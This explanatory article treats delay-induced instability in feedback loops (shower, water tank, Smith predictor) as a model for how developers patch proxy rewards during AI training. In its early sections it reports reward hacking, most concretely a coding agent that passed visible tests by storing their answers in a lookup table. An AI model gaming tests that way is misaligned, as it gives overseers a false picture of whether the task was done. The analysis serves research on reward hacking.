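# Delay-induced instability in feedback control and its application to proxy correction

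## Feedback, delay and proxy rewards

Delay-induced instability is the tendency of a feedback loop to make an error worse when its corrections arrive late. A feedback loop measures what a system is doing, compares the measurement with a target and uses the difference to correct the system. Thermostats, autopilots and people who reorder stock for a shop all work this way. By the time a late correction acts, the error that prompted it may have shrunk or changed sign, and the correction can then push the system away from its target.

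AI developers do something similar when they train models. They reward a model according to an imperfect measure of what they want, and repair the measure when the model learns to game it. The engineers' account of late correction may not apply to those repairs.

### A shower with late hot water

The usual classroom example is a shower. The bather puts a hand in the water, finds it too cold and turns the tap towards hot. *Introduction*, a set of course notes on control engineering, draws this as a loop in which the hand is the sensor and the bather is the controller. The controlled system, which control engineers call the plant, runs from the tap through the pipes to the showerhead.

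The notes contrast this with open-loop control, in which the bather picks a tap setting from experience and leaves it alone. This works only to the extent that the bather understands the shower correctly. It fails when somebody flushes a toilet or the mains water is colder in winter. Feedback handles both because the bather responds to the water as it comes out.

How strongly the corrector responds to a given measured error is the correction gain. In the shower it is how far the bather turns the tap for each degree of error. A larger gain usually gets the water to temperature sooner, though too large a gain causes trouble of its own. Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, puts the gain and the lateness of the hot water into one line:

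$$\frac{dT(t)}{dt} = -k\,T(t-d)$$

Here $T$ is how far the water is from the ideal temperature, $k$ is the gain, and $d$ is the time the water takes to get through the pipes. The left side is how fast the temperature is changing now, which depends on what the bather felt $d$ seconds ago. The interval $d$ is the dead time, a pure delay between an action and the first sign of its effect.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the water is at 28 °C, the bather wants 38 °C, and the dead time is 20 seconds. The bather checks the water every 10 seconds and each time turns the tap by the full error. At the first check, the bather turns the tap up enough to add 10 degrees. Ten seconds later the water feels the same, so the bather turns it up by another 10. The water reaches 38 °C after 20 seconds, but after 30 it is at 48 °C, because the bather made the second turn for an error that the first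 had already corrected. This is overcorrection, a correction that carries the system past its target to an error of the opposite sign.

Either a lower gain or a shorter delay would have helped. If the bather had turned the tap by half the error each time, the water would have peaked at 40.5 °C. If the hot water had arrived before the second check, there would have been no overshoot even with the full correction. In a laboratory exercise at the University of Cambridge, engineering students control a real shower heater and find that more gain improves control up to a point, and that late measurements can make the loop unstable. Control Global, a trade outlet, lists damaged equipment, injury and death among the possible results of an industrial loop that overcorrects as the impatient bather does.

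### Rewards that stand in for a goal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output or takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The policy is the trained model viewed as a rule for choosing outputs or actions.

Ideally, the reward would measure exactly what the designers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls that quantity the true reward and notes that designers cannot access it during training. Instead, they train the policy to maximize a proxy reward, a signal they can measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) traces the problem to the difficulty of expressing high-level human goals in precise mathematical terms.

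If people can recognize good behaviour but cannot write down a rule for it, developers can train a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements and supplies the proxy reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which they preferred, and fitted a neural network so that the preferred clips tended to get the higher total reward. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a verifier instead, a simpler automated check that compares a response with a known solution or runs its code against tests (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026, *Verifier Errors in RLVR*).

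Either kind of proxy can be wrong about particular outputs. An exploit is a behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the intended goal. The clearest examples are programs that pass the tests they were given and fail on other inputs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, and held back a second set that combined the same features. One task was to write a C compiler. The agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and produced a program that looked up the answers. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

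Earlier in the same run Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the others. The search procedure around the agent discarded it, because the lookup table scored higher. (This was a search over candidate programs and involved no training of the model, but selection by a proxy score does the damage in both settings.)

### Divergence, and the case for continual correction

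Optimizing a flawed proxy can raise the true reward at first and then lower it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small exact model with a few possible outputs, each with a known true reward and a known proxy score. As the optimization grew stronger, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40, even though the proxy did not change. The early improvement is not guaranteed, because the true reward fell from the start with a second proxy in the same model, which badly overrated an output that the starting policy could easily reach.

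*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a real training run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored outputs, while the true reward stayed near zero. The outputs filled with citations and legalese. Divergence can therefore mean that the true reward falls, or only that it stops following the proxy. Both are examples of Goodhart's law.

A proxy that designers fix before training amounts to open-loop control, because they don't adjust it in response to results. The obvious remedy is to close the loop by using feedback to correct the proxy. The claim examined here is that a fixed proxy diverges from the intended goal under heavy optimization, but continued human correction may keep the divergence small. Christiano and colleagues gave an early version of this claim, reporting that collecting human comparisons during training kept the policy from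 exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The claim also has a formal version, a theorem on proxies that designers update at regular intervals.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, compared ongoing feedback with a frozen reward model on nine Atari games. In their normal procedure, they repeatedly trained the policy for a while, had an annotator compare clips from its recent play, and refit the reward model. They then froze the final reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the normal procedure in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.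 They explain that when feedback continues, annotators can mark an exploit down as soon as it features significantly in the policy's play.

This is evidence for the claim, but the conditions were favorable. In most of these runs, the annotator was a program that compared clips by their true game score. Christiano and colleagues' human contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and nobody had to deliberate over what had gone wrong. Even so, in some of Ibarz and colleagues' runs with continuing feedback, performance dipped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. The experiments support quick correction in Atari games but provide little evidence about correction that takes days or weeks.

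### Proxy correction as a feedback loop

When developers find an exploit they apply a patch, which is a change to the proxy reward, its data or the training environment that is meant to remove the exploit. Put beside the shower, the arrangement looks like this:

| Part of the loop | Shower | Proxy correction |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled system | Tap, pipes and water | The policy |
| Sensor | Hand | Evaluation of the policy's behaviour |
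| Controller | Bather | Developers |
| Control action | Turning the tap | A patch |
| Correction gain | Turn of the tap per degree of error | Strength of the patch for a given amount of exploitation |
| Dead time | Travel time of the hot water | Time from the patch to the first change in behaviour |

The comparison has precedents. *World of Showers*, a chapter in a textbook on business modelling, uses the shower as a metaphor for goal-seeking in organisations. *Out of Control* (2025), a position paper, argues that AI alignment work should make more use of formal control theory. Because it only argues for trying these tools, the table above still needs separate evidence.

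The sensor, which has to detect exploits of the proxy reward, needs the most care. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record is not enough for this in general, even though it contains every output and every score. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and the record holds no other information about correctness, then the record has the same statistical distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Detecting an exploit therefore requires outside information, such as an audit that independently checks whether a high-scoring output was correct.

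Gain is easiest to see in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), which describes a way to patch learned rewards for simulated robots. The patched reward is the original reward minus $\lambda S$, kept within fixed bounds. $S$ runs from 0 to 1 and is larger the closer the robot's state is to one that a check has flagged. $\lambda$ sets how much reward the patch takes away, so it is almost a direct setting for gain. Most patches have no such setting, so a developer who adds twenty tests or a thousand new comparisons can only judge the gain afterwards, from how much the behaviour changed.

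### Four parts of the correction delay

The correction delay is the time from when an error appears to when its correction takes effect. For a proxy reward, it consists of the time spent on detection, diagnosis, repair and retraining.

The detection delay lasts until somebody notices the exploit. Ibarz and colleagues drew their clips at random, and random checks are slow to find rare exploits, so they tend to find them after they have spread. For example, if 1% of outputs use an exploit, an auditor who checks 50 random outputs a day has about a 40% chance of seeing one on any given day, and takes two and a half days on average to see the first. If the share reaches 10%, the daily chance is above 99%.

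The next step is diagnosis, which means working out why the behaviour is rewarded. A gap between visible and held-out test scores is not enough to identify the cause. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, and its monitor inspects the solutions for answers copied from the tests. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and never made the features work together. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. A hasty diagnosis can therefore lead to a patch that makes the problem worse.

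Repair covers building the patch and checking that it does no harm elsewhere. Malomgré and Simoens's procedure searches for suspicious high-reward states, verifies them, builds a patch, and tests it against demonstrations of behaviour worth keeping. It rejects or narrows any patch that takes reward away from those demonstrations. This is a useful breakdown of the work, but their verifiers were fast programs and they did not evaluate slower ones such as human review, so their results are little help in estimating how long people would need.

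The last part is retraining. After a patch changes the reward, the policy behaves as before until training on the new reward changes it. The dead time in the table falls in this part. Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, human comparison and reward-model fitting in parallel, which presumably kept the dead time short.

Theory gives some support for adding the four parts into one number. *Delay and delay margin*, from the same course notes as the shower example, explains that engineers can lump all the delays in a loop into one if every component is linear and does not change over time. A policy in training is nonlinear and does change, so the sum is a first approximation. The delay for such a policy is probably best measured by how much optimization happens before the correction takes effect. If a team pauses training while it writes a patch, days pass, but the policy gets no further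 practice at the exploit.

### What the comparison has to predict

Almost any effort to fix something will fit a table like the one above. *Introduction* lists staffing levels, vaccination campaigns and content moderation among possible control systems. For the mapping to be useful, gain and delay have to predict when correction fails. With the same proxy and the same kind of patch, a long enough delay should make a correction that used to work overshoot. A gentler patch should then stop the overshoot, though the response will be slower.

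A failed correction supports the delayed-controller model only if the timing or strength of the correction made the difference. Suppose developers catch a policy storing test answers in tables and penalize all stored tables. If the policy then avoids tables even where a good programmer would use one, and the next patch loosens the penalty too far, the developers have overcorrected in both directions, as the bather does with the shower. If the policy responds to the first patch with a quite different exploit, the shower comparison explains much less, because nothing in a shower corresponds to the search for new exploits. Correction can also fail because no audit caught the exploit or because the developers misread its cause, and either could happen without any delay.

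## How delay destabilizes a simple loop

A water tank is simple enough to show, with arithmetic a person can do by hand, how gain and delay together decide whether a correction works. Water leaves the tank at a steady rate. A controller measures the level and sets a valve at the far end of a long pipe. The pipe runs only partly full, so a change at the valve takes $T$ seconds to reach the tank. When the level is too high, the controller cuts the inflow in proportion to the error, and when it is too low, the controller raises the inflow in the same way. If $x$ is the level error, then

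$$x'(t) = -K\,x(t-T)$$

This is Budd's shower equation with water level in place of temperature and $T$ for the dead time. The gain $K$ sets the correction rate as a fraction of the measured error per second. At $K = 0.1$ per second, a measured error of 10 cm produces a correction of 1 cm per second.

Without the dead time, the error would shrink as $e^{-Kt}$ and never cross zero. A higher gain would only make it shrink faster. Any overshoot in this loop therefore comes from the delay.

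### Phase lag from dead time

Suppose the flow at the valve rises and falls in a smooth, repeating cycle. The flow into the tank follows the same cycle $T$ seconds later, so the delay changes the signal's timing but not its size.

The effect of a delay depends on the length of the cycle. A delay of 10 seconds is a tenth of a 100-second cycle, a quarter of a 40-second cycle and half of a 20-second cycle. Engineers express this fraction as an angle, called the phase lag. A full cycle is 360 degrees, or $2\pi$ radians, so the three lags are 36, 90 and 180 degrees. In the 20-second cycle, the flow into the tank peaks just as the flow at the valve reaches its lowest point.

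In symbols, let the signal at the valve be $\sin \omega t$, where $\omega$ is its frequency in radians per second and one cycle lasts $2\pi/\omega$ seconds. At the tank it is

$$\sin\big(\omega(t-T)\big) = \sin(\omega t - \omega T)$$

The size is still 1, and the lag is $\omega T$, which is proportional to frequency. *Delay and delay margin* notes that this is unusual. The lag from an ordinary component levels off at high frequency, while the lag from a delay grows without bound. A delay that hardly affects slow corrections can therefore ruin fast ones.

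### The limit on gain times delay

To see when the tank becomes unstable, follow a repeating error once round the loop. The error $\sin\omega t$ produces a flow correction of size $K$. The tank accumulates flow, so the effect on the level builds up over time, and adding up $K \sin \omega t$ gives a wave of size $K/\omega$ that lags by a quarter of a cycle. The pipe adds a further lag of $\omega T$. Because the controller subtracts its correction, the error comes back as

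$$-\frac{K}{\omega}\,\sin\!\left(\omega t - \frac{\pi}{2} - \omega T\right)$$

Feedback corrects errors because the minus sign makes the returning wave oppose the original. But a lag of half a cycle, or 180 degrees, also flips the wave's sign. If the tank and pipe together lag by that much, the two flips cancel and the correction adds to the error. The loop is on the edge of instability when this happens at a frequency where the wave returns at its original size (*Stability margins*, from the same course notes). An oscillation at that frequency then continues without any outside input.

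The wave comes back at its original size when $K/\omega = 1$, so the crossover frequency is $\omega = K$. The total lag there is $\pi/2 + KT$. What remains before the lag reaches $\pi$ is the phase margin, and dividing it by the crossover frequency gives the delay margin:

$$\text{phase margin} = \frac{\pi}{2} - KT, \qquad \text{delay margin} = \frac{\pi/2 - KT}{K} = \frac{\pi}{2K} - T$$

Both are positive only if $KT < \pi/2$, or about 1.57. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) confirms that this condition is exact. Every error dies out when $KT$ is below $\pi/2$, and some errors grow when it is above. Gain and delay enter only as a product, so halving the delay allows twice the gain.

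At the limit, the tank contributes a quarter of a cycle of lag and the pipe must contribute another quarter, so the delay $T$ is a quarter of the cycle and the cycle lasts $4T$. Substituting $x = \cos(\pi t/2T)$ into the tank equation with $K = \pi/2T$ confirms that this oscillation neither grows nor shrinks.

Above the limit, the equation predicts swings that grow forever. A real tank can't produce these because its valve can only open and close so far. *Delay Differential Equations*, a textbook-style chapter, works through a version with an extra term $-x^3$, an immediate pull towards the target that is strong only when the error is large. The oscillation starts at the same limit, initially as a cosine with a period of $4T$, and the extra pull keeps its size finite.

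### When the oscillation disappears

A stable loop can still swing back and forth many times before it settles. To find out when it doesn't, look for an error that simply decays, $x = e^{-rt}$ for some positive rate $r$. Putting this into the tank equation gives

$$r = K e^{rT}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad KT = rT\,e^{-rT}$$

The expression $u\,e^{-u}$ is largest at $u = 1$, where it equals $1/e$. A purely decaying solution therefore exists only if $KT$ is at most $1/e$, about 0.37. For larger values every solution oscillates. When $KT = 1/e$, the decay rate is $1/T$, so the error falls by 63% in each dead time after the initial transient.

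*Differential equation with a small delay* reports a more general 1973 theorem by Driver, Sasser and Slater, which gives the conditions under which a loop with a short delay behaves like one with no delay. The theorem covers equations with an additional undelayed term, and its threshold becomes $KT < 1/e$ as that term approaches zero.

A tank anywhere in the wide range between 0.37 and 1.57 overshoots but eventually settles. Overshoot alone therefore doesn't show that the loop is unstable. An observer has to check whether the swings that follow grow or shrink.

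### One overshoot, step by step

Suppose the dead time is 10 seconds. The stability limit is then $K = 0.157$ per second, where the loop oscillates with a period of 40 seconds. The oscillation disappears at gains of 0.037 or less. At $K = 0.1$, the phase margin is $1.571 - 1 = 0.571$ radians, or 32.7 degrees, and the loop remains stable with up to 5.7 seconds of additional delay.

The water level is on target until somebody empties a barrel into the tank and raises the level by 10 cm. The controller responds at once, but the pipe is still full of water that the controller released before the level rose.

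| Seconds after the jump | Flow arriving at the tank | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Normal flow, released before the jump | +10 cm |
| 10 to 20 | Reduced flow, set while the error was +10 cm | 0 |
| 20 to 30 | Reduced flow, set as the error fell from +10 cm to 0 | −5 cm |
| 30 to 40 | Increased flow, set as the error went from 0 to −5 cm | −1.7 cm |
| 40 to 50 | Increased flow, set as the error went from −5 to −1.7 cm | +2.1 cm |

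The overshoot starts at 20 seconds, when the level is exactly on target and the controller has stopped correcting the flow. Between 10 and 20 seconds, while the error fell steadily from 10 cm to zero, the controller kept the flow reduced. All the water released in that time is still in the pipe, and it reaches the tank at the reduced rate, so the level falls to 5 cm below the target.

The level reverses direction at 30 seconds, one dead time after it crossed the target. Every swing has this same delay, because the level stops changing only when the tank receives water that the controller released when the error was zero. The next peak is 2.4 cm above the target, at about 53 seconds, and each later swing is a little under half the size of the one before.

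With the gain doubled to 0.2, past the limit, the same accident sends the level 15 cm below the target and then 21 cm above it. With the gain at 0.037, the level returns to the target without crossing it. The controller follows the same rule in all three cases and measures the level perfectly.

### The delay margin of other loops

The formula for the tank is a case of a more general one:

$$\text{delay margin} = \frac{\text{phase margin in radians}}{\text{crossover frequency}}$$

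Mirkin, in *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10*, derives the delay margin for a loop that is stable without added delay, has a single crossover frequency, and attenuates very fast signals. He also shows that the phase margin alone doesn't determine how much delay a loop can tolerate. Two of his loops have a phase margin of 135 degrees, but the one that crosses over at 0.1 radians per second tolerates about 23.6 seconds of added delay, while the one that crosses over at 10 radians per second tolerates about 0.24 seconds.

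Raising the gain usually reduces the delay margin in two ways, by increasing the crossover frequency and lowering the phase margin. In an exercise from *Delay and delay margin*, a tenfold increase in gain cuts the delay margin from 3.49 seconds to 0.296. Most of the loss comes from the crossover frequency, which rises from 0.5 to 5 radians per second, while the phase margin falls only from about 100 degrees to 85.

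Some loops have several crossovers, which are frequencies at which a signal returns at its original size. An engineer then has to calculate the delay margin at each crossover and take the smallest, which may not occur where the phase margin is smallest. A worked example in Stolp's *Gain, Phase, and Delay margins* (2014) has phase margins of 40 degrees at 650 radians per second and 75 degrees at 5,000. These correspond to delay margins of about 1.07 and 0.26 milliseconds, so increasing delay destabilizes the loop at the higher-frequency crossover first, even though the phase margin there is larger.

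A real loop also rarely has a single delay. If some of the water took a short pipe and some a long one, the tank would receive a blend of older and newer corrections. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014) proves that, for a given average delay, such a blend is stable whenever the same loop with one fixed delay is stable. The proof requires that very long delays become exponentially rare. Treating the average as a fixed delay is therefore cautious for loops of this kind, but less so if a few corrections arrive extremely late.

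### A ceiling on speed

A delay also limits how fast a loop can respond, however good its controller. The best that any controller could do is reproduce the target perfectly, one dead time late. *Limitations for SISO systems* starts from this ideal and asks what it does to disturbances. For a disturbance of frequency $\omega$, the fraction that remains after correction is

$$\left|1 - e^{-i\omega T}\right| = 2\left|\sin\frac{\omega T}{2}\right|$$

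For slow disturbances this is roughly $\omega T$, which reaches 1 when $\omega$ is about $1/T$. At that point the feedback no longer reduces the disturbance, so the crossover frequency should stay below about $1/T$. The exact expression reaches 1 at a cycle length of $6T$. With a dead time of 10 seconds, an ideal loop would amplify a disturbance with a 50-second cycle.

The tank with $K = 0.1$ is right at this ceiling. It is still stable, but its phase margin of 32.7 degrees is below the 45 to 60 degrees of Mirkin's rule of thumb. Prediction can remove much of the oscillation from a loop with a known delay, but it cannot make the first correction arrive sooner.

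### Errors that grow by themselves

The error in the tank stays where it is until a correction arrives. Other errors shrink without help or grow until something stops them. An exploit can behave like a growing error, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and the more often the policy uses an exploit the more often training can reward it. A single extra term describes both possibilities:

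$$x'(t) = a\,x(t) - K\,x(t-T)$$

If $a$ is negative, the error shrinks by itself, which raises the limit on the gain, though sometimes only slightly. *Delay and delay margin* gives an example with $a = -1$ per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, where the gain has to stay below about 8.4. A tank with the same delay would have a limit of 7.9. If the error shrinks by itself at a rate at least as large as the gain, no delay can destabilize the loop.

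If $a$ is positive, the error grows, and it doubles every $0.69/a$ seconds when nobody corrects it. The gain must exceed $a$, or the correction cannot keep up even with a constant error. It must also stay low enough to avoid a growing oscillation. To find this upper limit, put a steady oscillation $x = \cos\omega t$ into the equation. The two sides match only if

$$a = K\cos\omega T, \qquad \omega = K\sin\omega T$$

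Eliminating $\omega$ gives the longest delay that a gain $K$ can tolerate:

$$T_{\text{max}} = \frac{\arccos(a/K)}{\sqrt{K^2 - a^2}}$$

Nishiguchi (2021) proves in *Stability region and critical delay* that the loop is stable for every delay shorter than this value and unstable for every longer one. He credits the original analysis to Hayes. When $a = 0$, the formula gives the tank's limit, $\pi/2K$.

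Dividing the first matching condition by the second gives $aT = \omega T/\tan\omega T$ at the limit. Since the tangent of an angle between 0 and $\pi/2$ is always larger than the angle, $aT$ must be less than 1 whatever the gain. The longest tolerable delay approaches but never reaches $1/a$ as the gain falls towards $a$. Because the doubling time is $0.69/a$, proportional correction can work only if the delay is shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

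The same result follows without trigonometry. When the gain is barely above $a$, growth and correction almost cancel, leaving the error to change at a rate of about $a$ times its change over the last $T$ seconds. If the error is drifting at a steady rate, that change is $T$ times the rate, so the drift produces a new drift $aT$ times as fast. When $aT$ is above 1, the drift keeps getting faster. A higher gain does not help, because it causes the oscillation.

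For $aT = 0.5$, the condition at the upper limit becomes $\tan\omega T = 2\omega T$, which gives $\omega T = 1.166$. The highest stable gain is then $a/\cos 1.166$, or about $2.54a$. The gain must therefore lie between $a$ and $2.54a$. With a delay of 10 seconds, that means between 0.05 and 0.127 per second, compared with anything up to 0.157 for the tank. The same calculation for other delays shows how quickly the range narrows:

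| $aT$ | Delay in doubling times | Stable gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | $a$ to $5.66a$ |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | $a$ to $2.54a$ |
| 0.75 | 1.08 | $a$ to $1.51a$ |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | $a$ to $1.17a$ |

In the last row, a corrector who misjudged the right strength by 20% would fail in one direction or the other. This matters for proxy rewards, where developers usually learn the gain of a patch only after they have applied it. If an exploit doubled every 100 training steps, a proportional response would have to take effect within 144 steps, and in practice well before that. (Patches that come in separate rounds have similar limits, with the delay counted in rounds.)

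The body corrects some growing errors with a correction strength well below the upper limit. *Dynamics of a Mathematical Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Population Model* (2017) models the stem cells that produce blood, and its equation for small departures from the healthy state has this same form. In that equation, $aT$ is about 0.06 and the delayed correction is about $3.1a$, while the upper limit would be near $27a$.

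### Better controllers for growing errors

A more elaborate controller can exceed the proportional limit, but not by much if it must also cope with an uncertain delay. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, showed that for one steadily growing error, a linear controller with fixed settings can tolerate a delay of at most $2/a$, twice the proportional limit, if it must also work at all shorter delays. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, note that this bound is tight in the simple case, so controllers can come arbitrarily close to it. Middleton and Miller warn that the controller they used to show this may have very poor margins and is not meant for practical use.

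For an error that does not grow by itself, like the tank's, they found no such cap. A controller can tolerate any delay if its gain is low enough. If the error does grow by itself, the controller fails once its gain falls to $a$.

Practical limits are stricter. *Limitations for SISO systems* says that a loop needs a bandwidth of more than about $2a$ to control a growing error, where bandwidth is roughly the highest frequency at which the loop still works. Combined with the bandwidth ceiling of $1/T$, this requires $aT$ to be below about 0.5. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, recommends keeping $aT$ below 0.33, which limits the delay to about half the error's doubling time. His reason is that, at some frequency, the loop must magnify measurement errors by at least $e^{aT}$, so a long delay makes even a stable loop very sensitive to noise.

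Åström's example is a person balancing a stick on a fingertip. A short stick falls faster than a long one, and the person's nervous system takes about 0.07 seconds to respond. With that delay, his rule gives a minimum length of about half a metre, which fits the common experience that a broomstick is much easier to balance than a pencil. A camera-based controller with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance a 4 cm stick. Stein (2003) observed that most of the dangerous uses of automatic control involve systems that diverge too fast for a person to control by hand.

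## The Smith predictor on a process with long dead time

The tank's controller overshot because it didn't account for the corrections still in the pipe. In 1957, Otto Smith proposed a remedy now called the Smith predictor. His controller runs a model of the process alongside the real one and acts on the model's undelayed output.

### A process that takes 94 seconds to respond

MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* applies the Smith predictor to a type of process common in chemical plants. A change at the input has no effect on the output for 93.9 seconds. The output then covers 63% of the remaining distance to its new value every 40.2 seconds, which is the process's time constant. The process gain is 5.6, so one extra unit at the input eventually adds 5.6 units at the output.

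The standard controller for such a process is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which responds to both the current error and the accumulated error. With a proportional gain of 0.0501, the output overshoots a little after a change of target and settles in about 600 seconds. When MathWorks raised the gain to 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1, the response became faster, but the overshoot grew a great deal and the loop moved quickly towards instability.

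The tank formula gives a rough estimate of the limit. In this design the controller's integral term nearly cancels the process's 40-second lag, and what remains behaves like a tank with $K = 0.0059$ per second. $KT$ is about 0.56, below the limit of 1.57. A fuller calculation gives a limit of about 0.14 for the proportional gain, 2.8 times the original setting.

### The block diagram

Smith's scheme keeps the PI controller but changes the signal it acts on. Every control action goes to both the real process and a model of it. The model computes what the output would be with no dead time, then delays a copy of that result by 93.9 seconds to predict the current sensor reading.

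The scheme subtracts this delayed model output from the measurement. The difference reflects whatever the model missed, such as a disturbance or an error in its process gain. The scheme smooths this difference with a filter and adds it to the delay-free prediction. The PI controller then acts on the gap between that sum and the target.

*Predictive Control*, a textbook chapter, gives a second interpretation of the same diagram, in which the Smith predictor is an ordinary PI controller that subtracts from the error the predicted effect of every control action taken during the last dead time. The controller therefore accounts for corrections that have not yet affected the output.

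Suppose again that a barrel of water raises the level by 10 cm in the tank with a dead time of 10 seconds and a gain of 0.1. With a predictor, the level stays 10 cm above the target for the first 10 seconds, then falls to 3.7 cm above it by 20 seconds and 1.4 cm by 30 seconds. It never crosses the target, whereas the ordinary controller with the same gain took the level 5 cm below it.

### Why the delay drops out

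If a linear component receives a signal of the form $e^{st}$, it returns the same signal multiplied by a factor that depends on $s$. For a delay of $T$ the factor is $e^{-sT}$. Let $C$ be the controller's factor and $G$ the factor of the process without its delay, with hats on the model's versions of $G$ and $T$. For a target $r$, control action $u$ and output $y$, and leaving out the filter, the diagram becomes

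$$u = C\Big[r - \hat G u - \big(y - \hat G e^{-s\hat T}u\big)\Big], \qquad y = G e^{-sT}u$$

Eliminating $u$ gives

$$\frac{y}{r} = \frac{C G\, e^{-sT}}{1 + C\hat G + C\big(G e^{-sT} - \hat G e^{-s\hat T}\big)}$$

The values of $s$ that make the denominator zero describe how the loop behaves without external input. An error dies out if its $s$ has a negative real part and grows if the real part is positive. For a process that is stable by itself, the denominator therefore determines whether the loop is stable.

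If the model is exact, the two terms in the last bracket cancel and the denominator is $1 + CG$, the same as for this controller on a process with no delay. In an ordinary loop, the denominator is $1 + CGe^{-sT}$, which still contains the delay. The numerator contains $e^{-sT}$ in both cases, so the output with the predictor is exactly the delay-free response, $T$ seconds late.

The predictor let MathWorks raise the proportional gain to 0.574, more than 11 times the original. With these settings, $CG = 0.08/s$ and the denominator is zero only at $s = -0.08$, so the error decays with a time constant of 12.5 seconds. Multiplying the gain of 0.08 by the 94-second delay gives 7.5, almost five times the stability limit for an ordinary loop of this kind. The calculated output does not respond for 94 seconds after a change of target, then comes within 2% of the new value in another 50 seconds.

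The predictor helps less when the output has to recover from a disturbance, because the controller has no warning of it and the output moves for the first dead time as if there were no controller. *Predictive Control* splits the accumulated error after a lasting disturbance at the input into two parts, one of which is the process gain times the dead time and does not depend on the controller. In the MathWorks example, that part is 526 for a disturbance of one unit. The total error is about 708 with the predictor and its filter, only a quarter less than the 944 with the PI controller.

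### When the model is wrong

Any mismatch between the model and the process leaves a nonzero term in the last bracket of the denominator, which brings the delay back into the stability equation. MathWorks tried the same controller on two altered processes. One had a gain of 5, a time constant of 38 seconds and a dead time of 90 seconds, and the other had a gain of 6, a time constant of 42 seconds and a dead time of 100 seconds. The predictor and the PI controller were both sensitive to the changes.

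When the target of the second process changes from 0 to 1, the model predicts a response at 94 seconds, but the real one begins at 100. For those six seconds the measurement is below the model's output, so the controller increases its control signal. When the response arrives, it rises to about 1.07, because the real gain is 7% higher than the model's. The increase in the control signal reaches the output one dead time after it is made, and by calculation the output peaks at about 1.17, some 220 seconds after the target changes. In the first process, where the response is earlier and weaker than the model predicts, the output stalls about 10% below the target until the next correction arrives.

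Neither of these errors comes near to making the loop unstable. Changing one property of the process at a time, with the filter removed, gives the following calculated limits:

| Property of the process | Value in the model | Real values for which the loop is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 5.6 | Anything up to about 11.6 |
| Time constant | 40.2 s | Anything above 20 s, and some way below |
| Dead time | 93.9 s | Within about 19 s either way |

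The loop tolerates a gain twice as high as expected but fails if the dead time is 20% off. MathWorks first added a filter with a time constant of 20 seconds, which doubled the tolerance for dead-time errors to about 40 seconds. It later replaced this with a filter that rolls off earlier, which made the responses of the three processes more alike but slightly slowed the response when the model was exact.

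### Why a fast predictor has a small delay margin

Suppose the model is right about everything except the dead time, which is off by $\Delta$ seconds. The last bracket is then the difference between two copies of the same wave, one shifted by $\Delta$. As with the disturbance that an ideal delayed loop leaves behind, this difference is as large as the original wave once the shift reaches a sixth of a cycle, or 60 degrees. It can then sustain an oscillation if the controller responds at the frequency where this happens. For a small $\Delta$ that frequency is high, so only a fast controller responds to it. *Predictive Control* therefore requires $\Delta$ to stay below $\pi/3$ divided by the controller's bandwidth in radians per second.

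This limit, measured in seconds, depends on the controller's speed and hardly at all on the dead time. The chapter applies one PI design to two processes that differ only in their dead time, which is 2 time constants in one and 8 in the other. After a change of target, both give a response of the same shape. Their delay margins are nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.56 time constants, but these are 27% of the shorter dead time and 7% of the longer one, so an engineer would have to measure the longer dead time to within a much smaller percentage.

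The usual safety checks can miss a small delay margin. Grimholt and Skogestad, in *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, cite a 1980 proof by Palmor that a predictor with very high gain can have a good phase margin but an arbitrarily small delay margin. Such a loop has several crossover frequencies, and the high ones set its delay margin.

A Smith predictor can also become unstable when the real delay is shorter than the model's. Grimholt and Skogestad tuned one tightly for a process whose dead time and time constant were both 1. The loop was unstable when the real dead time was 0.45 to 0.66 shorter than the model's. It was also unstable when the dead time was 0.48 to 0.85 longer, became stable again for somewhat longer dead times, and was unstable for all those at least 1.38 longer. An ordinary controller on the same process becomes unstable only when the delay is too long.

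They conclude that engineers should generally give up the Smith predictor in favour of a well-tuned PID controller, which is a PI controller with an extra term for the error's rate of change. They compared the controllers at equal robustness, measured by how much the loop amplifies disturbances at the worst frequency. At one typical level of robustness, the predictor did 11% better than PI on a process that was all delay. When the delay equalled the time constant, the predictor did 23% better than PI, but PID did 27% better than PI. On a process close to a tank, the predictor did 8% worse than PI.

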